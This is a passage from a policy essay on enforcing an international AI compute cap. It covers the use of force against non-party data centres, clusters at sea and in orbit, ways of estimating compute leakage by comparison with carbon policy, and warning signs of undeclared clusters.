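The legal basis for using force is contested. The UN Charter forbids force except with the Security Council's approval or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that self-defence may have to be pre-emptive because of the scale and speed of the threat. Many lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but few would extend that to a data centre. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These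 show that powerful states do such things, but not that the law allows them.

Supporters of using force can answer that nobody could stop a finished superintelligence, so the last chance for self-defence comes before the training run ends. That follows if one accepts the danger, which is the real point of disagreement. The argument doesn't justify force to protect a cap with a more ordinary purpose, such as keeping rivals level, and the drafter of such a cap should go no further than sanctions.

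The parties promise one another not to treat a Protective Action as aggression, but that promise doesn't bind the host, which hasn't agreed to it. The host and its allies keep their right of self-defence. The parties also can't threaten force to make the host sign, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force. Economic pressure doesn't void a treaty under that article.

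Force may also be ineffective. Destroying chips does not remove a model that the developer has already copied elsewhere, and a large cluster can pass the draft's limit in about a day, so a strike makes sense only against a large site under construction or a very long training run. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the 1981 strike led Iraq to start a secret and more determined weapons programme. A haven's government might react in the same way, by splitting its compute among hidden sites.

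The evidence could be wrong as well. A bitcoin mine is hard to distinguish from an AI cluster in overhead images, and governments have gone to war over weapons that turned out not to exist. The parties should have to offer the host an inspection, with a short deadline, before they do anything that damages property. An innocent host could then clear itself, and a refusal would be evidence against the host, though not proof. The draft lets the council ask a non-party for information but doesn't require the parties to offer an inspection.

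In many cases it is simpler for a party to order its own company to shut down a cluster. American companies run many of the largest data centres abroad, and because they have to obey American courts, nobody needs to bomb those sites.

Even the milder steps can be called unfair, because two powers would write the rules, keep most of the world's chips and punish countries that had no say. Their best reply is that a run cap forbids the same runs in California and Shenzhen as in the haven. They couldn't say this of a stock cap, which gives the founders the largest allowances, so its drafters would have to offer later members a real share. Under either cap, small states would find the rules easier to accept if they had seats on the council.

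### Members that leave

The most dangerous haven might be a country that leaves the agreement with a large legal stock of chips. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must hand over or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking machines. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves.

A state determined to leave could ignore these duties, and the other members would then have to rely on sanctions. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that let either side shut them down permanently. Chips could require regular approval from several states to keep running. Or members could put important clusters in third countries, which could seize them if the owner's state withdrew. Such a host would be almost the opposite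 of a haven, and small neutral countries might find that role profitable too.

### Clusters at sea

The state responsible for a cluster on a ship or platform depends on where the cluster is and whether it floats freely. Within 12 nautical miles of the coast, the coastal state is in charge. Between 12 and 200 nautical miles, the coastal state still has jurisdiction over artificial islands and commercial installations, so it is responsible for a data centre fixed to the seabed. A ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of its flag state. The law is least clear about a platform fixed to the seabed beyond 200 nautical miles, and a treaty should assign responsibility for it to the home state of whoever built or runs it.

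People have already tried to create havens for ordinary computing. In 2000 a company called HavenCo began renting out servers on Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast whose occupants claimed it was an independent state. HavenCo offered customers a way to avoid other countries' laws, but it attracted few of them, depended on the mainland for supplies and data links, and fell out with Sealand's self-declared royal family. It had closed by 2008 without the British government having to raid it.

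Floating data centres are becoming more practical, and OpenAI and Samsung agreed in October 2025 to work on them. Such a cluster would be easier to control than one in a haven's interior, because a ship needs fuel, crew and repairs. The parties could require every ship entering their ports, whatever its flag, to declare any cluster above the reporting size and show records of its use. A vessel moored permanently in a haven's waters should count as being in the haven.

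A stateless ship has even less protection. Schuler reports that on 1 December 2026 an EU naval force boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it had no nationality. The right to board such a ship doesn't clearly include a right to seize its cargo, so a party would also need a domestic law allowing it to confiscate forbidden clusters.

A properly registered ship is harder to reach, since boarding normally needs the flag state's consent. The United States set a precedent for getting that consent in advance in 2004, when it signed agreements with Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands that let it ask to board ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. Under the agreements with Liberia and Panama, it may treat two hours without an answer as permission. All three countries are flags of convenience, and they signed because the agreements did not burden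 their ordinary customers. Similar agreements on compute with the same countries would cover about 45% of the world's shipping capacity.

### Clusters in orbit

In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud put a satellite into orbit with one H100, far fewer than the 16 chips at which the MIRI draft would require a party to declare a cluster. A cap based on location would miss larger clusters in orbit, because nobody owns outer space and the chips there would not count towards any state's total.

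Space law assigns responsibility more firmly than the law of the sea does. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state answers for its companies' activities in space and must authorise and supervise them. The state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. A separate convention makes every "launching state" liable for damage, including the state that arranges the launch and the state whose territory or launch site is used. Selling the satellite doesn't end that liability, so an owner can't get rid of it as easily as a shipowner changes flags.

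A treaty on compute could build on these rules by treating the state of registry as the host and, if that state is a non-party, counting the cluster against any launching state that has joined. Suppose a company from State A buys a launch in State B for a satellite with 1,000 H100-equivalents, then sells the satellite to a firm in a haven but keeps using it. The cluster would still count against A or B, in an order set by the treaty.

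Prevention is also easier before launch than after. Only about a dozen states can put a satellite into orbit, and their regulators could refuse to license a launch unless the owner declared the chips aboard and accepted remote monitoring. Once the satellite is up, inspectors can't visit it, and destroying it would scatter debris through orbits that others use.

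## Measuring how much compute has leaked

Even with chip embargoes, sales bans and pressure on host governments, some compute will get out. The parties need an estimate of how much, or they can't judge whether to tighten the cap, leave it alone or give it up. Leakage is the compute that appears in non-parties because of the cap, as a share of what the cap removed among the parties:

leakage = extra compute in non-parties ÷ compute removed among the parties

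Suppose a cap leaves the parties with 2,000,000 fewer H100-equivalents than they would otherwise have had, and non-parties with 300,000 more. Leakage is then 300,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 15%, and the world total is 1,700,000 lower. At 100% leakage, the cap would only have moved compute from parties to non-parties, and above 100% it would have increased the world total.

Chips in a country outside the treaty have not necessarily leaked, because the treaty may count them against the home states of the companies behind them. State A's 510,000 chips abroad would be leakage if the treaty counted chips only by location and the cap had driven them there, but not if it also counted chips that State A's companies own, run or rent. The formula's numerator should include only chips that no party's cap covers.

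### How much growth to expect anyway

Growth that is "more than expected" is hard to measure because compute is growing almost everywhere, with or without a treaty. The formula comes from climate economics, where both halves measure a change from "business as usual", a forecast of what would have happened without the policy. Every leakage figure therefore depends on a forecast that nobody can check against observation.

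Small errors in the forecast have a large effect on the leakage estimate. Suppose non-parties start with 2.7 million H100-equivalents, a realistic figure for a treaty between the United States and China alone, and have 5.7 million a year later. Suppose also that the cap has reduced the parties' compute by 2 million.

| Forecast growth in non-parties | Expected stock | Extra chips | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
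| 90% | 5,130,000 | 570,000 | 28.5% |
| 100% | 5,400,000 | 300,000 | 15% |
| 110% | 5,670,000 | 30,000 | 1.5% |

The leakage estimate also depends on the forecast of how much compute the parties would have had without the cap. Suppose that forecast is 24.6 million H100-equivalents and the parties have 22.6 million with the cap, so the cap appears to have removed 2 million. If the forecast was 5% too high, the cap removed 770,000, and the same 300,000 extra chips abroad amount to 39% leakage. If it was 5% too low, leakage is 9%.

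Compute outside the agreement can also grow for reasons unrelated to the cap. The *Compute Forecast* from the scenario project Europe 2031 puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 5% and describes a hypothetical policy that triples it by 2031. If Europe stayed outside a treaty and did this for industrial reasons, the new data centres would look like leakage.

The parties can reduce the problem by fixing the baseline before the cap starts. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to build, so construction of nearly all the new sites that open in a non-party during the first year and a half will have begun before the treaty took effect. The treaty's technical body could list those sites in advance and examine any that aren't on the list. This works less well for rented compute, which can move to a new customer in a day. An owner can also put more chips than planned into a listed building.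 Some listed projects will never open, so the baseline will overstate growth and hide some leakage.

Another method is to compare non-parties with one another. If the cap is causing the growth, compute should grow faster in countries that already host the parties' developers than in countries with no such ties. The comparison can't detect an effect of the cap that reaches all non-parties equally, such as a fall in chip prices.

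Whichever method they choose, the parties should publish the baseline forecast, with a range, before the cap begins. After that, governments that dislike the cap will argue for a low baseline, which makes leakage look high, and its supporters will argue for a high one.

### What carbon policy predicted, and what happened

Climate economists have studied leakage for decades because a factory can move from a country that charges for carbon dioxide to one that doesn't. They use models to predict leakage before a policy starts and statistical studies to look for it afterwards.

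In *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (2013), Branger and Quirion pooled 310 model estimates from 25 studies of carbon leakage, the share of emissions cuts in some countries that is offset by increases elsewhere. Without a charge on imports from countries that don't price carbon, the estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. With such a charge, like the one the EU now applies to steel and cement, the mean was 6%. When other differences between the models were held constant, the charge reduced leakage by about six percentage points.

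*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a newer review, gives a higher figure. It covers schemes in which governments limit emissions and let companies trade permits. Leakage rates in 25 modelling studies ranged from about −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. A negative rate means that emissions also fell outside the scheme, for example because cleaner technology spread. Part of the difference from the older review probably comes from the choice of models. Models that simulate a whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than the others and made up most of the 2013 sample.

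For every extra ten percentage points of world emissions that a scheme covered, predicted leakage fell by about 4.7 percentage points. A single country can matter far more than its share of emissions suggests. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage from European producers to foreign competitors fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's effort, because China is a huge market that makes a lot of energy-intensive goods. China would matter to a compute treaty for a similar reason, because it is the most likely alternative supplier of chips.

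The observed effects are much smaller for ordinary trade. Chen and colleagues found three sound studies of international trade, which gave 13 estimates. The pooled effect was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.09), so the schemes had no detectable effect on trade. Overall, they also found no significant evidence that companies moved emissions to their own subsidiaries elsewhere, although studies of China's regional pilot schemes did find this.

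Investment is the exception, with a pooled effect of 1.07 (interval 0.54 to 1.59) from 25 estimates in four studies. Some of the studies count the subsidiaries that companies open in unregulated places, so this isn't a leakage rate. It shows that companies placed new investment elsewhere, but not how much carbon moved with it. In China's pilots, companies did this within about four years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne.

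One reason for the weak results on trade is that European governments gave vulnerable industries most of their permits for free in the years the studies cover, so those industries had little cost to escape. Leakage would also be low at first under a compute cap with generous allowances, but the parties could not conclude from this that the cap would hold once they tightened it.

Electricity is perhaps the closest comparison to rented compute, since both reach the buyer over a wire. Models of California's scheme, which covers power stations there but not in neighbouring states, predicted leakage of 42% to 45%. The observed effect across American schemes was 0.22, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.46, so it could be zero. Power plants outside the schemes burned more gas, but some of that increase would have happened anyway because gas became cheaper.

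### Why chips may move differently

Cement is heavy and cheap, so producers rarely ship it far, and a steelworks is a huge investment that its owner expects to run for decades. Chen and colleagues report that investment leakage in France and Germany was stronger in industries that are "footloose" (easy to relocate) or need less capital. AI compute needs a great deal of capital but is still footloose, because most of that capital is in equipment that can be moved. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for the building, land and utilities. Owners also replace chips every few years, which gives them regular chances to install the next generation elsewhere. Customers can rent compute abroad without moving anything.

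A cap also gives a stronger reason to move than a carbon price does. A steelmaker that pays for its emissions can still make steel, but a developer can't lawfully do a run that exceeds the cap.

Other differences suggest that compute would leak less than carbon. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas almost any country can make cement, and carbon policy has no real equivalent to a chip embargo on non-parties. A cluster also needs a large, steady supply of electricity, which many small countries don't have. And a treaty that counts foreign clusters against a company's home state removes the gain from moving, unlike a carbon scheme based on the factory's location.

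Leakage can also happen through cheaper inputs. When a group of countries burns less coal, the price drops and other countries burn more. Under a stock cap, the parties would similarly buy fewer chips, and without an embargo manufacturers would offer the surplus to non-parties at a discount. Leakage could then rise even if no developer moved abroad.

The carbon numbers don't apply directly to compute, but they suggest that models may overstate how much existing trade will shift, and that new building sites are a better place to look for leakage than existing ones.

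### Where AI compute is now

The usual figures come from a 2025 dataset. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States hosted around 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in March 2025 and China around 15%. But Pilz, Rahman and colleagues estimate in *GPU Clusters* that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the total performance of such clusters. The Chinese entries are also rounded. In the same dataset, China's share is about 40% at the start of 2022, but the dataset's creators think this may reflect thin data rather than a real peak.

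The newest estimate uses customs records and figures for domestic chip production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share didn't necessarily fall from 75% to 72%, because the 75% figure comes from a sample of large clusters at a single date, while the 72% figure adds up chips over several years. An analyst who switched sources partway through a treaty could report leakage that hadn't happened or miss leakage that had.

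The total is less certain than these percentages suggest. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. If the total is 15 million, 18% is 2.7 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on China's computing systems as a lower bound because so little information is public.

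Smuggling makes the count more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That range is 1.3 million wide, more than four times the 300,000 extra chips in the example at the start of this section. A leak of 300,000 would be about 2% of the world total, and no public dataset is accurate enough to find it by subtraction.

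The distribution of compute looks very different when it is counted by owner or by cloud region. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count of cloud regions, the areas in which providers group their data centres. It found 49 regions with AI-capable chips in the United States and China together and 52 in the rest of the world. A region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with a few hundred thousand, so the number of regions is a bad measure for a stock cap. It is more useful for a low run cap, because each of those 52 regions may hold enough chips to break one.

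### What different coalitions would cover

These shares give a rough idea of how much compute a treaty would cover on its first day. The table uses the 72% and 10% above and Europe's 5%. The last column adds clusters that American companies run in countries outside the treaty. In the data-centre survey by Richardson and colleagues, American companies operated 48% of projects outside the United States, measured by investment value. That figure includes projects in China, and the survey has no figure that excludes them, so the column assumes that American companies run half of the compute outside the United States and China.

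| Members | Located in member states | Also counting clusters abroad run by American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States and China | 18% | 18% |
| United States | 72% | 81% |
| United States and Europe | 77% | about 84% |
| United States and China | 82% | 91% |
| United States, China and Europe | 87% | about 94% |

The 81% figure is higher than the earlier one of about 76% because the earlier calculation used an older, lower estimate of the American share. Investment value is only a rough guide to chips, so the last column could easily be off by several points.

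A treaty between the United States and China could cover about nine-tenths of the world's AI compute if it also applied to American companies abroad. The remaining tenth would be roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A coalition of middle powers would cover less than a fifth of the world's compute, and its caps would mostly limit its own members.

### Totals and single clusters

Whether 15% leakage is tolerable depends on what the cap is for. A stock cap is usually meant to slow the growth of AI computing worldwide, so its benefit depends on the total. Each leaked chip offsets one that the cap removed, so at 15% leakage the parties keep 85% of the benefit. If they want more, they can lower the cap or add members.

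A run cap can fail because of a single cluster. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, 300,000 H100s working together would finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in

10^27 ÷ (300,000 × 0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4 million seconds, or about 39 days.

So the same 15% that a stock cap could survive would defeat a run cap of 10^27 in less than six weeks, if the chips were in one place. How the chips are divided therefore matters a great deal:

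| How the 300,000 chips are divided | Time for each cluster to do 10^27 FLOP | Time for each cluster to do 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 300,000 | 39 days | 56 minutes |
| 30 clusters of 10,000 | 3.2 years | 28 hours |
| 2,300 clusters of 130 | 246 years | 90 days |

Under a cap of 10^27, the parties can tolerate leakage as long as the sites stay scattered and unlinked. Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24, even scattered leakage is a problem, since any of the 2,300 tiny clusters could break the limit in about three months. Leakage of just 0.1% would be 2,000 chips, enough to finish a forbidden run in six days.

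The leakage rate can be zero while the run cap fails, because the formula counts only chips that the cap drove abroad. A non-party could do the forbidden run on a cluster it built years before the treaty. The fifth-largest AI data centre in the world by power is DayOne's site at Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia, with 473 MW of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. If it used 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent, as Google's Omaha site does, it would hold roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents and could do 10^27 FLOP in about a month. If Malaysia stayed outside the agreement, such a run would be possible there from the day the agreement began.

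The chance of a breach also adds up across countries in a way that the total doesn't show, since the world's stock of chips might hardly change. If thirty non-parties each have an independent 2% chance of hosting a forbidden run in a given year, the probability of at least one run is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%.

A run cap needs a different statistic, and the most useful is probably the shortest time in which any cluster in a non-party could finish a run at the limit. This requires no baseline, since it doesn't matter why the cluster is there. The parties would need to update it often, because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

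A cap meant to keep rivals level also requires measuring who uses the leaked chips. The balance barely changes if 300,000 chips are spread among a hundred banks and universities, but if one developer has them all, its rivals will want as many, and the treaty may not last long.

### Warning signs

Leakage estimates arrive late and are imprecise, so analysts should also watch for warning signs in individual countries. Four practical signs are chip imports that exceed declared capacity, new power contracts, more rental income than the known chips could earn, and sudden changes of ownership.

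The import check works without the haven's cooperation, because the countries that sell to it or buy from it keep their own customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, though it isn't proof, since customs offices can classify goods in transit differently.

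The same method works for a cluster that stays in the haven. Suppose a country imports $3 billion of AI servers in a year. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, that is about 96,000 chips. If its data centre operators declare 60,000, then 36,000 are unaccounted for. Some may be in warehouses. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about three months between a chip's sale and its use. Analysts should compare whole years, or at least quarters, because monthly figures vary widely. In the Federal Reserve's series, world imports of AI-related goods fell by 17% between January and February 2022.

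Chip imports can also be checked by estimating them in two ways. Epoch AI made two estimates of smuggling into China, one from evidence of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and one from the resale market inside China. Every smuggled chip must leave that supply chain and enter that market, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and their ranges do overlap substantially. The parties could likewise compare chips missing from their sellers' records with chips for sale in a haven. This would miss chips that a lawful owner in a non-party keeps and rents out.

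Power contracts give the earliest warning, because a developer needs to secure electricity long before it installs any chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre by compute, has 946 MW of power capacity and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a 100 MW contract would serve about 118,000 H100-equivalents. An aluminium smelter or a bitcoin mine would sign a similar contract, so this sign is useful mainly when the buyer is a company with no known industrial business. Once the site is running, its electricity bill provides another check. Epoch AI says that AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average. If a site is declared at 20 MW but draws 50 MW, it has more equipment than was declared.

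Rental income can reveal undeclared chips or customers paying a hidden premium. The host in the earlier example, with 50,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour, should earn $876 million a year. If the operators' accounts or the country's export statistics show $1.5 billion, the operators have about 36,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, or customers are paying 71% above the normal price, or both. The parties would want to know about either. A shortfall could also be a sign that a state project is using its own chips, since those would earn no rent.

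Customers sometimes travel to the country where the chips are. Fortune (2025) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take them home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports.

Changes of ownership are stronger evidence when many happen at once. A few data centres are sold every year for ordinary reasons, but if twenty change hands in the month after the parties announce an ownership test, the owners are probably adapting to it, as depositors did when tax treaties reached their havens. Analysts can also look for sites bunched just below a reporting threshold. If the parties require reports above 1,000 H100-equivalents and a country has forty sites with 900 to 1,000 but only three with 1,000 to 1,100, somebody is keeping sites small to stay under the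 limit. Chen and colleagues describe something similar in carbon schemes, where size thresholds push production towards smaller firms that the rules don't cover. That happened inside the regulated areas, so the parties should run the same check in their own countries.

Malaysia had several of these signs together, including the trade gap, the visiting engineers and Megaspeed's disputed chain of owners. C4ADS (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Its ownership changed in 2023, but Epoch AI didn't publish its analysis of the 2024–25 trade figures until September 2026, and the United States didn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List until that November. Such a delay is acceptable for a stock cap, because most of the chips will still be there to count, but a forbidden run of 39 days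 would have ended long before anyone read the figures.
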